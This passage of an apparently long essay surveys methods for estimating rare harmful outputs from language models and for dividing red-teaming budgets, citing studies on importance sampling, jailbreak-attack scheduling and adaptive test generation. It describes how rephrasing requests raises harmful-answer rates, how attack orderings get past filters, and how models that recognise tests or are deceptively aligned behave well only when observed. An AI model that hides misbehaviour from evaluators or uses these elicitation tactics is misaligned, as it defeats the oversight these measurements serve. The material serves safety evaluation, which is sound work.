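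These comparisons are uncertain for the rarest targets. A target with a probability of one in a billion came up only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate used as its true probability has a standard error of about 48%. GA-AMLS can also arrive at activations that no actual text would produce. The set-up is also far from practice, because users don't type random strings of tokens, and a developer worried about one token could block it.

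### Forecasting from a small test

If 1,000 test prompts all get harmless answers, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 300,000 failures in 100 million prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from such a test by measuring each prompt's *elicitation probability*, r(x), the probability that prompt x produces a harmful output. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 2% will usually pass a single trial, but the highest elicitation probabilities in the test indicate how often a larger set of prompts might produce harmful outputs.

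Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a formula for how Q(n) grows with n:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Jones and colleagues fit the constants C and k to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then use the formula to estimate Q(n) for larger n. In a test of 1,000 prompts, those ten cover the range from the worst prompt in 100 to the worst in 1,000. Suppose Q(n) is 0.034% at n = 100 and 0.25% at n = 1,000. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 8 to 6, which is a factor of 0.75, and each further tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

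| Number of prompts, n | −ln Q(n) | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.00 | 0.034% |
| 1,000 | 6.00 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 4.50 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 3.38 | 3.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.53 | 8.0% |

Testing each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably produce no harmful answers. But the formula predicts that the worst of a million prompts would get a harmful answer about one time in 12.

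To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these prompts and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest elicitation probability.

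Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of those misses presumably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole sample.

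Most of this work measured the probability that a model would output one fixed sentence of instructions, because the model can compute that in a single run. This left out other sentences with the same information, so it understated the risk. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any prompt would have more than a 50% chance of producing it.

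The total risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 prompts each have a 0.003% chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%. Blocking the worst prompts would hardly reduce the total risk.

The same method can forecast misbehaviour that nobody is trying to cause. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to set up a model for tasks such as sales or medical advice, and measured how likely the model was under each one to pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, the case in which a developer most needs a forecast.

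The forecast mainly assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. Attackers break this assumption when they change their prompts in response to the model's answers. A single unusual kind of prompt can also make the forecast wrong. If one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that always works, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing it, and the trick can't then be inferred from the ten worst prompts in the test.

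### Asking the same question 10,000 times

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model's answers to the same prompt vary. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set, to five small models with downloadable weights, all trained to refuse such requests. They did not add any jailbreak. For each request, they recorded the *greedy* answer, in which the model picks its most likely token at every step, and then drew 10,000 random answers. A language model judge rated each answer from 0 to 1, and ratings of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

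| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Whether Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B looks safer depends on how many answers the tester samples per request. The two models tied on greedy answers. With up to about 1,000 random answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond that number it answered more requests harmfully.

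The last column counts a request the same whether it gets one harmful answer or 9,000, so it is not a failure rate. It is also sensitive to rare mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would make about 63% of requests seem to get at least one harmful answer. Such mistakes probably don't explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, because the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. They could do so only if the judge wrongly flagged Llama's answers far more often than Olmo's.

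### A less safe copy as the proposal

Random sampling needs about a million answers to a single request to measure a probability of one in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10%. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They sample from a less safe copy of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

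Testers of self-driving cars have to use recordings of real traffic to estimate how likely each drive is. Testers of language models can calculate an answer's probability under both models exactly, by multiplying the probabilities each model gives to the answer's tokens. For a fixed prompt, this avoids one of the largest sources of error in car testing.

The remaining statistical problem is that the weights can vary enormously if the copy differs too much from the original. One remedy is to mix the two models' probabilities at each token. If the original has a share α in the mixture, no token can contribute a factor above 1/α. But the factors multiply across tokens, so this limits the weights much less than Hesterberg's mixture of whole cases does. With α = 0.5, the weight of a 20-token answer can still reach 2²⁰, or about a million.

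The other remedy is to have the copy write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, and only the opening affects the weight, however long the answer is. This should work best if the opening largely decides whether the model helps or refuses, which would make the first few tokens the critical states. Angell and colleagues choose the settings automatically on a tenth of the 313 requests, then use one copy for all of them.

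With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 random answers. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than random sampling. About 500 were enough to estimate a harmful-answer probability of around one in 10,000, while 500 random answers would have a 5% chance of including a harmful one. The method also measured how often models flattered users or made up facts in response to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of answers needed most where that behaviour was rarest.

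The check provides little evidence about the rarest cases, though, because Angell and colleagues left out every request for which none of the 10,000 random answers was harmful. For one request to Phi-4, they estimate a probability of five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible amount of random sampling. The method also requires the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it if the developer keeps them private.

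### The same request in other words

The probability of a harmful answer can be low for one wording of a request and much higher for another. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewrites weren't meant to trick the models and mostly kept the meaning, but the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewrite.

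Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the difference, but when Angell and colleagues sampled answers to the rewrites with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear after fewer attempts. Someone seeking a harmful answer may therefore do much better by rephrasing the question a few times than by repeating it thousands of times. A tester who measures r(x) very precisely for one wording learns little about the risk from the topic.

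One way to allow for this is to estimate r(x) for many wordings and work out how often a new one would exceed some threshold τ. If a share F of wordings stays at or below τ, the chance that at least one of n new wordings exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

With F = 99.9% and n = 1,000, for example, the chance is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and accurately predicted the results for the other 70%. This was an easy test because they split the rewrites at random. Almost every request had some of its 25 versions in both groups, so the test included almost no unfamiliar topics.

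### Down to one in a billion

Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful behaviour to build the less safe copy and choose its settings. If the behaviour is rare enough, finding those examples is itself a rare-event problem. Yang and colleagues avoid this in their method, *iterative unalignment*, which trains the proposal by changing the model's weights. Instead of waiting for the rare event to occur, the training follows a *surrogate*, a score that the tester can calculate for every output and that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. Each training step increases

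S − λR

where S is the surrogate, R measures how far the proposal has moved from the original model, and λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too small, the proposal concentrates on a few ways for the event to happen and neglects the rest. If it is too large, the event stays rare. The method adjusts λ during training according to how unevenly the weights are spread.

Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that obtains special permissions and then deletes files. A score for the whole sequence may be hard to write, but the sequence must include a delete command, so the surrogate can reward just that command. The proposal will then also produce harmless attempts to delete files without the permissions, which wastes samples but doesn't bias the estimate. A surrogate that leaves out some ways of deleting files is much worse, because the proposal may then almost never produce them.

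In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues studied a much simpler event, the appearance of a particular token in a short text beginning "Once upon a time". They used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. This event makes the method easier to check because the model gives the target token an exact probability at every step, even when it picks another token. The sum of these probabilities until the token first appears, averaged over many ordinary texts, equals the probability that the token appears at all. Because every text provides information, the researchers could find the true probability of events as rare as one in a billion to within about 1%.

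They then measured how many samples each method needed to come within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time.

| Event (GPT-2 Small) | Probability | Samples needed, random sampling | Samples needed, after training | Saving in samples | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in a 50-token text (average of ten) | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,100 | 84,000 times | 950 times |
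| Three tokens in a given order, 10-token text | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, 10-token text | 3.7 in a million | 800,000 | 4,096 | 196 times | 11 times |
| Three tokens in a given order, 10-token text | 1 in 10,000 | 29,000 | 256 | 113 times | None (2.4 times slower) |

On the single-token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even with training included. Training takes 38,400 texts for each such event, so the method is more efficient only when the event is very rare. This advantage also shrinks quickly when the event requires several tokens, and still more when they can come in any order, because the proposal then has to cover many more ways for the event to happen. For 10-token texts of similar rarity, the method also needed more samples on the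 larger model, about 1,400 for Gemma-2 compared with about 350 for GPT-2 Small.

Even in the best cases, the estimates are quite uncertain. With 128 samples after training, 95% of the estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. The estimate for an event that occurs once in 100 million answers might therefore fall anywhere between one in 1.5 billion and one in 7 million. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that range runs from two harmful answers a day to about 370.

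These results also come from events that a developer could measure without importance sampling, by adding up the token probabilities. Developers have no such shortcut for measuring how often answers are harmful, so they would want importance sampling for that, but nobody can check its estimates as thoroughly.

### Giving promising answers more attempts

Liu and colleagues' method, *weighted ensemble sampling*, uses only the original model. It generates many answers in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then copies some and drops others so that each group gets about the same number of continuations.

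Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and five look as if they might turn harmful. The method reduces the 95 harmless-looking answers to 50 and increases the five suspicious ones to 50. Each group keeps its total weight, so each harmless-looking answer now has a weight of 0.95/50 = 0.019 and each suspicious one 0.05/50 = 0.001. If three of the suspicious answers and none of the others end up harmful, the estimate is 0.003. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it less precise.

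It is hard to tell early which answers are promising. The judge's rating of half a sentence is not very informative, so Liu and colleagues first group the answers by the model's activations and switch to the judge's rating later. They tested this on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, using a prompt that leads to a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. In 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the best setting was as precise as random sampling with about 2.2 times as many samples. Using the judge's rating alone was only as precise as random sampling with 0.38 times as many samples, and using random groups was as precise as 0.18 times as many, so poor grouping was much less precise than random sampling.

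The same calculation gives about 0.6 for Angell and colleagues' method in this test, so it too was less precise than random sampling. Their saving of 10 to 20 times evidently doesn't carry over to every model and prompt.

Liu and colleagues report that some of their average estimates were within 1% to 4% of the true probability, but they estimated that probability from only about 13 toxic stories, with a standard error of 28%. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B are less impressive than they look because the harmful answers there weren't very rare. For a request with a 2.6% chance of a harmful answer, their estimates varied between runs by about 0.5 percentage points, as they would have with random sampling. For a request with a 0.25% chance, their estimates varied less than with random sampling, but they repeated that test only five times.

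Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. After sampling, Liu and colleagues lowered the judge's threshold, which made the event 6.6 times as common. When they reused the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because its proposal concentrated on answers that met the old definition. The estimate from weighted ensemble sampling was within about 2% when the method used the activations. Developers revise their definitions of harm often enough for this to be useful, though ordinary random samples have the same advantage.

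### The judge's own error rate

All these methods can make harmful answers easier to find, but none of them can correct a judge that misclassifies the answers. Let r be the true probability of a harmful answer, m the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then even a perfect sampling method measures

r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

If the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, the measured failure rate will be about 100 times too high. An accurate measurement needs a judge with a false-alarm rate well below one in a million, and measuring a false-alarm rate that low is another rare-event problem. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by using events that a program can check exactly. Human reviewers could check the flagged answers, but would not see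 the harmful answers that the judge missed. Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that the judge doesn't detect.

### Longer tasks

Yang and colleagues' texts had at most 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason step by step before answering. An agent that runs commands on a computer for an hour may write many thousands of tokens. If the original gives each token a probability 2% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 2.7 after 50 tokens and about 10⁴³ after 5,000. To avoid such large weights, the proposal would have to change the odds only in the few states that decide whether the task ends in harm, as in the traffic tests. Weighted ensemble sampling doesn't have this problem, but it would need a way to tell which runs are promising thousands of tokens in advance.

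Conversations add another unknown, because the user's next message depends on the model's answer. Angell and colleagues suggest using a simulated user. Given the same conversation so far, the simulated user's messages have the same probability whether the original model or the copy is answering, so those probabilities cancel out of the weights. But the estimate is then a failure rate with simulated users, and errors in how they behave can affect it, just as errors in a traffic model can affect a car's estimated crash rate.

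### When a model recognises the test

The state includes everything in the prompt, including any signs that the prompt is a test, such as an artificial scenario or a question that nobody would ask in earnest. If a model behaves better when it detects such signs, the measured failure rate will be lower than the rate in use. Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 prompts in use. If it recognises 90% of test prompts and never fails on those, the measured rate is one in 10,000. If the next version recognises 99% of test prompts, the measured rate falls to one in 100,000, and the developer may report a tenfold improvement although the model is no safer in use.

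Taking more samples doesn't help, because the tester is measuring r(x) accurately for the wrong prompts. Sampling from a less safe copy of the model doesn't help either if the tester weights the copy's answers correctly, because the weights recover how the original model behaves on the test prompt, including how it behaves well when observed.

Wu and Hilton discuss the extreme case, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. They suggest drawing prompts from a distribution so broad that every prompt the model could receive in use has at least a tiny chance of being drawn, and estimating the probability of a catastrophic action. The definition of a catastrophic action would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't take one by accident.

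This would require estimates for much rarer events than anyone has yet measured reliably. If realistic prompts make up one in a billion of the broad distribution and the model misbehaves on 1% of them, the tester has to estimate a probability of one in 100 billion. Importance-sampling methods would also have to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour, which could be very hard if the model responds only to a clue that is difficult to fake. This is one reason Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD, which don't need to find such a prompt, even though importance sampling did better in their experiments.

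A more practical step is to make test prompts resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from earlier use or from a small trial release, and continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after the full release. Prompts from real users should contain fewer signs that the model is being tested, but they can't include uses that people discover only once a more capable model is available.

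## How should a red-teaming budget be divided?

A red team usually has one budget for finding failures, measuring how often they happen, and looking for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. The best way to spend it on one of these aims can be almost useless for another.

### What 100 trials can buy

Suppose an airline uses a language model as a customer-service agent, and customers ask it only for lookups and payments. Lookups fail 20% of the time, and payments fail 5% of the time. The testers give each failed lookup an impact of 1 and each failed payment an impact of 5. Lookups make up 90% of requests, and the testers can run 100 trials.

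To find as much harm as possible, the team should run its trials where the failure probability times the impact is highest. This product is 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 for a lookup and 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 for a payment, so all 100 trials should go to payments.

To estimate the overall failure rate, the team should give each group trials in proportion to its share of requests times √(f(1 − f)), the same rule as for splitting a test between critical states and the rest. This product is 0.36 for lookups and 0.022 for payments, so lookups should get 94 trials and payments 6.

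| Lookups / payments | Failures expected | Impact found | Standard error of the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 | 5 | 25 | No estimate |
| 50 / 50 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 5.1 points |
| 94 / 6 | 19.1 | 20.3 | 3.8 points |
| 100 / 0 | 20 | 20 | No estimate |

Testing only payments finds the most harm but provides no information about 90% of requests. That ranking also depends on the testers' score of 5 for a failed payment. At a score of 4 the two groups would tie, and at 3 testing only lookups would find the most harm.

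Discovering new kinds of failure is a different problem, because a second failure of a known kind is worth nothing. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, studied this problem for electricity grids. An operator may have more than 100,000 possible faults to simulate and only minutes to find the ones that could cause a blackout. Several sources each generate faults at random, and the operator must choose which source to query next.

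Their rule estimates the chance that a source's next suggestion will be a new dangerous fault. The estimate is the number of dangerous faults seen exactly once, divided by the number of suggestions from that source. If many faults have turned up only once, many more probably haven't turned up yet. I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised this estimator while working on German ciphers in the Second World War. The rule adds a bonus to the estimate for sources the operator has seldom asked, then picks the source with the highest total.

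Suppose the airline's testers have tried 50 lookups and 50 payments. Ten lookups failed, all because the agent misread a date, and two payments failed for two different reasons. The estimated chance of finding a new cause of failure is 0/50 for lookups and 2/50, or 4%, for payments. Payments therefore rank above lookups, but if the testers have tried only five cancellations, the bonus may rank cancellations above both.

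Bubeck and colleagues analysed an idealised case in which every source draws evenly from its own list, all the lists are equally long, and no fault is on two lists. In an example with three such lists, dangerous faults make up 50%, 10% and 2% of the entries, and the operator wants to reduce the undiscovered ones to 1% of each list. The best strategy needs ln 50 + ln 10 + ln 2 = 6.9 times as many draws as there are entries on one list. An even split needs 3 × ln 50 = 11.7 times as many, which is 70% more than the best strategy.

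### Thompson sampling

The airline example assumed that the team already knew the failure rates, but a team usually has to learn them as it spends the budget. If it always tests the group with the highest observed score, it can stop testing a group too early. For example, if payments fail 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that the first ten payment tests all pass. Payments then score 0 × 5 = 0, and the team may never test them again.

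*Thompson sampling*, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, avoids this by treating each failure rate as uncertain. A version for red-teaming works like this:

1. Give each group two numbers, α and β, both starting at 1.
2. Before each trial, draw a random failure rate θ for every group from the Beta(α, β) distribution. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it gets narrower as α + β grows.
3. Multiply each θ by the group's impact and test the group with the highest result.
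4. If the trial ends in a failure, add 1 to that group's α. Otherwise add 1 to its β. Then go back to step 2.

Beta(1, 1) treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After ten lookups with two failures, the distribution for the lookup failure rate is Beta(3, 9). After ten payments with no failures, the distribution for payments is Beta(1, 11), with a mean of about 8%. The team tests a payment next if the payment draw exceeds a fifth of the lookup draw, which happens about 59% of the time. So the team keeps testing payments despite the ten passes. If the next payment fails, the distribution becomes Beta(2, 11), and payments become even more likely to be chosen.

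*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how Thompson sampling differs from adding random choices. In its example, one option has succeeded in about 60% of 1,000 trials and a second in about 40% of 1,000 trials. A third also has an expected success rate of 40%, but based on only a handful of trials. Always taking the option with the best average would mean choosing the first forever. Random exploration would try the second option as often as the third, even though the second has almost no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling picks the three options with probabilities of 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each one is the best.

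Separating two groups with similar scores can take many trials. If the airline team ran 1,000 trials of each kind and the failures came out exactly as expected, Thompson sampling would still choose lookups about 7% of the time. This matters little, because testing a lookup finds on average only 0.05 points less harm than testing a payment. The assumption that failure rates stay fixed is a bigger problem when developers keep changing the system.

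### Fifty trials out of 824

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) compared several ways of dividing a budget among 70 airline-service scenarios from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to help a simulated customer while following company rules. They first recorded 824 trials, between 6 and 17 per scenario. Each time a method chose a scenario, it received the result of one of that scenario's recorded trials. They repeated this replay 30 times with the trials in different orders, using the same orders for every method.

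Before any trial, a fixed rule gave each scenario an impact score:

- 5 if the task involves an irreversible action
- 4 if it changes a booking and requires a payment or a confirmation
- 3 if it changes a booking but requires neither
- 1 if it only looks up information

The aim was to find failures with the highest total impact. The benchmark was the total someone could reach if they knew every recorded result in advance. With 50 trials, that was 50 failures with an impact of 5 each, or 250 points.

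| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest impact × observed failure rate | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

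The last method also uses what the testers know about a task before running it, such as whether it involves a payment or a change of date. After every trial, it fits a model that predicts each scenario's failure rate from these features, and it counts the prediction as two extra trials. If the model predicts that an untried scenario will fail 60% of the time, the scenario starts with Beta(2.2, 1.8) instead of Beta(1, 1).

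With 50 trials, Thompson sampling with task features found 215 points of harm, compared with 62 for an even split. One reason is that 24 of the 70 scenarios never failed in any recorded trial, and the even split used 34% of its trials on them, while Thompson sampling used 2.8%.

The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. With 50 trials, Thompson sampling with task features found 3.5 times as much harm as an even split. The ratio fell to 3.0 with 100 trials, 2.4 with 300 and 1.2 with 700. A budget of 700 covers most of the 824 recorded trials, so any two methods will choose mostly the same ones.

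Most of the gain doesn't require Thompson sampling. With 50 trials, choosing scenarios by their observed failure rate raised the share of achievable harm from 25% to 66%, and multiplying that rate by impact raised it to 82%. Both rules count an untried scenario as certain to fail, so that every scenario can get a turn, and pick at random 10% of the time. Thompson sampling with task features added only four points, so a small team with 50 trials could do almost as well by using the simple rule that multiplies by impact in a spreadsheet. With 100 trials, that rule was slightly ahead, though the difference may be due to chance. With 300 trials, Thompson sampling was clearly better, which Maji and Ghose Chowdhury attribute to the way it explores less as evidence accumulates, while the simple rule keeps exploring at the same rate.

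### Easy failures, counted many times

The replay was a favourable test for methods that learn from failures, because it contained so many of them. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's cost figures imply about 350 failures in the 824 trials, or 42%, although they describe failures as rare. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current one would probably fail much less often. If every scenario failed once in 1,000 trials, a test of 50 trials would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. The methods would then have only passes to learn from, and the choice of scenario would depend mainly on the impact scores.

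The total also counts repeated failures of the same scenario as much as failures of new ones. About 44 of the 50 trials chosen by Thompson sampling with task features ended in failure, but those failures could have come from just a few scenarios. Repeated failures help confirm that a problem is reproducible, but they are less useful to engineers who need a list of things to repair. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

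A team that wants to find a variety of failures could reduce a scenario's impact score each time the scenario produces a kind of failure the team has already seen. This change, which the replay did not test, would bring the objective closer to Bubeck and colleagues' discovery problem.

### Who sets the impact scores?

An impact score reflects the harms that testers already fear. The failures Thompson sampling found in its first 50 trials had an average impact of 4.9 out of 5, so nearly all of them involved irreversible actions, which the rule scores highest. But suppose a lookup sometimes shows a customer another passenger's passport number. The rule gives the task a 1 because it only reads information, so the method will rarely test it while it can find failures that score 5.

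Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a wrong or incomplete score could make a method systematically neglect scenarios with serious consequences. They also say that a scenario with no failures in a few trials isn't necessarily safe. Their scores stay fixed throughout the test, so even a failure that reveals the passport problem would not raise the score for lookups.

The size of the impact ratings matters as well as their order. If a team rates an irreversible error only five times as bad as a failed lookup, it could still spend tests on either, depending on how often each occurs, but the real ratio could be 100 or 100,000. At 100,000, the team would keep testing payments even if they failed once in a million times and lookups failed once in twelve. Criticality measures could replace some of this guesswork where a simulator can show how much harm an error does, though someone still has to choose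 the rewards that the simulator adds up.

I think the best reason to use impact scores anyway is that splitting the budget evenly implicitly gives every failure the same score, which is almost certainly wrong.

### When past results go stale

Teams usually have results from testing earlier models. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested how much such results help. The researchers had a library of 30 known attack methods and allowed five attempts per harmful request. On GPT-5.2, trying the methods in order of their past success rates produced at least one success for 77% of requests, compared with 19% for random order.

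Then the researchers added a filter that screens for harmful text. With the same order of methods, the success rate fell from 77% to 19%. The filter blocked some attacks that had worked before, but the order was also outdated. The method with the best past record fell out of the top ten, and the one previously ranked seventh became the best. Thompson sampling, which started from the past rates and updated them after each request, reached 25%. Combining past rates, new results and a language model's advice on which methods suited each request gave 35%. So at least 16 of the 58 points lost were due to the order rather than the filter's strength.

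Updating wastes some attempts when the old results are still right. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fixed order succeeded at the first attempt for 92% of requests and Thompson sampling for 86%, because Thompson sampling used some attempts to explore. The language model's advice also uses up budget. On GPT-5.2 without the filter, the advice took nearly five times as many tokens as the attacks, although the system could reuse about 90% of the advisor's input between requests at lower cost.

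A sensible rule is to start with past success rates but give them the weight of only a few trials, so that new results can quickly outweigh them after the defences change. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* gave them the weight of five trials.

### Searching with a paper trail

An adaptive search can be hard to check afterwards, because each test depends on the results of earlier ones. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records every step. One language model writes a test, the target model answers, and a third model judges the answer. The system stores the test, the answer, the judge's reasons and where the idea for the test came from. A reviewer can therefore see whether a test replayed a known case, adapted one, or came from the test-writing model.

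CART begins with one test in each of 12 risk categories. It then uses Thompson sampling to choose categories, and every fourth test starts from a known case if one is available. The model that writes the tests also has to vary details such as the language, the setting or the user's role, so that it doesn't keep rewording one successful test.

CART chooses which category to test using only the number of tests and failures. It also scores each failure for severity, but mainly to decide which ones people should review first. In the airline example, it would therefore test lookups, which fail more often, more than payments, where the expected harm is greater. A team that cares most about harm would need to multiply each draw by an impact score.

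Zhang and colleagues found more failures with CART than by replaying known cases unchanged, on every target model they tested both ways. This doesn't show how much CART's way of dividing the budget helped, because CART also rewrote the tests. A fairer comparison would rewrite the tests in both conditions and divide the budget evenly among categories in one of them.

### Back to the same weakness

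In one CART run of 99 tests, the first pass of 12 tests found nothing, and the thirteenth test found a weakness. Of the 87 tests after the first pass, 58 went to two categories. The other ten categories shared 29, which gave each about four tests including the first pass. A category that passed all four could have a failure rate above 50%.

This concentration helps a team understand a weakness it has found, but it doesn't help the team discover others. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) points out that repeated, similar attacks give a defender fewer kinds of failure to learn from. It follows up an experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues in which the attacks became less varied as an attacker and a defender trained against each other. CART's rule about varying the tests should help, but the system shows its test writer only the 12 most recent tests and the five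 that scored highest for risk, so the writer may repeat older ideas.

The failures that an adaptive search finds also can't be turned into a failure rate. Zhang and colleagues ran CART on a single target, Kimi K2.6, with 49 combinations of test writer and judge, and the share of tests that ended in failure ranged from 8% to 77%. Most of the variation came from the choice of test writer. Longer runs don't solve this. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, the failure rates barely changed after 225 tests, but they still ranged from 28% to 77% depending on the judge.

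Importance sampling can't correct for the uneven choice of tests here, because nobody knows how often real users would send a prompt that a language model invented.

### What a random reserve can show

A random reserve is a share of the budget that the team spends on cases it draws at random from real use, regardless of what the search has found. In the airline replay, the 10% of choices made at random came from the same 70 scenarios as the rest, whereas a random reserve can include tasks that nobody listed.

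*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to decide when to stop testing. The method calculates an upper limit on the probability that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure. The limit holds with 95% confidence even if the team checks it after every trial and stops as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary confidence limit doesn't allow this, because a team that checks often enough may eventually see a low value by luck.

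The guarantee also holds when the search selects some of the cases, as long as the team knows how much this changes each case's probability and always draws a fixed share of the cases from real use. If that share is 20%, no failure can have a weight above 5, as in Hesterberg's mixtures.

Li and colleagues tried their method on records of people using coding agents, in which they had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. Even a fairly weak guarantee, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%, required about 3,000 sessions on average. When an AI judge did most of the labelling, the method needed about 900 trusted labels instead of 3,000, but nearly 9,000 sessions.

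The limit also gives every new kind of failure the same weight, whether the system misspells a file name or deletes a database. Testing 200 random cases has only an 18% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases, so an aimed search is a much better use of trials for rare disasters that the team can already imagine.

### A possible split

A team with 1,000 trials and no strong reason to favour one aim could reasonably start with 500 for search, 300 for estimation and 200 for the random reserve.

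The search should multiply impact by the estimated failure rate, using either Thompson sampling or the simple rule. The airline replay supports this fairly well when budgets are small and failures are frequent, but it covers only one old model and one kind of task. Discounting repeated failures also seems sensible, though the evidence comes from theory and from a different field.

The 300 estimation trials should come from real use and be divided among groups of requests according to each group's size and how much its results vary. The mathematics is solid, but the gain can be modest when failures are common. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped exam questions by difficulty, which they judged by how inconsistent a smaller model's answers were. On average, they needed 23% fewer labelled answers than with random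 selection. They also kept the division fairly even by letting no group get more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another. This limit seems wise, because the smaller model can be confident about questions that the larger one gets wrong. When they tried importance weights instead, those questions got such large weights that the estimates were no better than with random selection.

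The team could run half of the random reserve at the start and half at the end. The first half would give the search some leads that don't depend on anyone's impact scores. If the last 100 random cases reveal no new kind of failure, then by the rule of three the chance that the next case reveals one is below about 3%. Li and colleagues' proof supports keeping a reserve but doesn't determine its size. The shares are a judgement, because no experiment described here compares a 50/30/20 split with any other.

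The division of the budget should also depend on the decision the team has to make. Early in development, when almost any serious failure is worth repairing, the team could move most of the trials set aside for estimating the failure rate to searching for failures. Before a release, it needs a failure rate more than another example of failure, so it should move trials from search to estimation. After the defences change, it should give old success rates less weight and draw a new random sample, because the earlier one came from a different system.

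## Do average robustness scores mislead about catastrophic failures?

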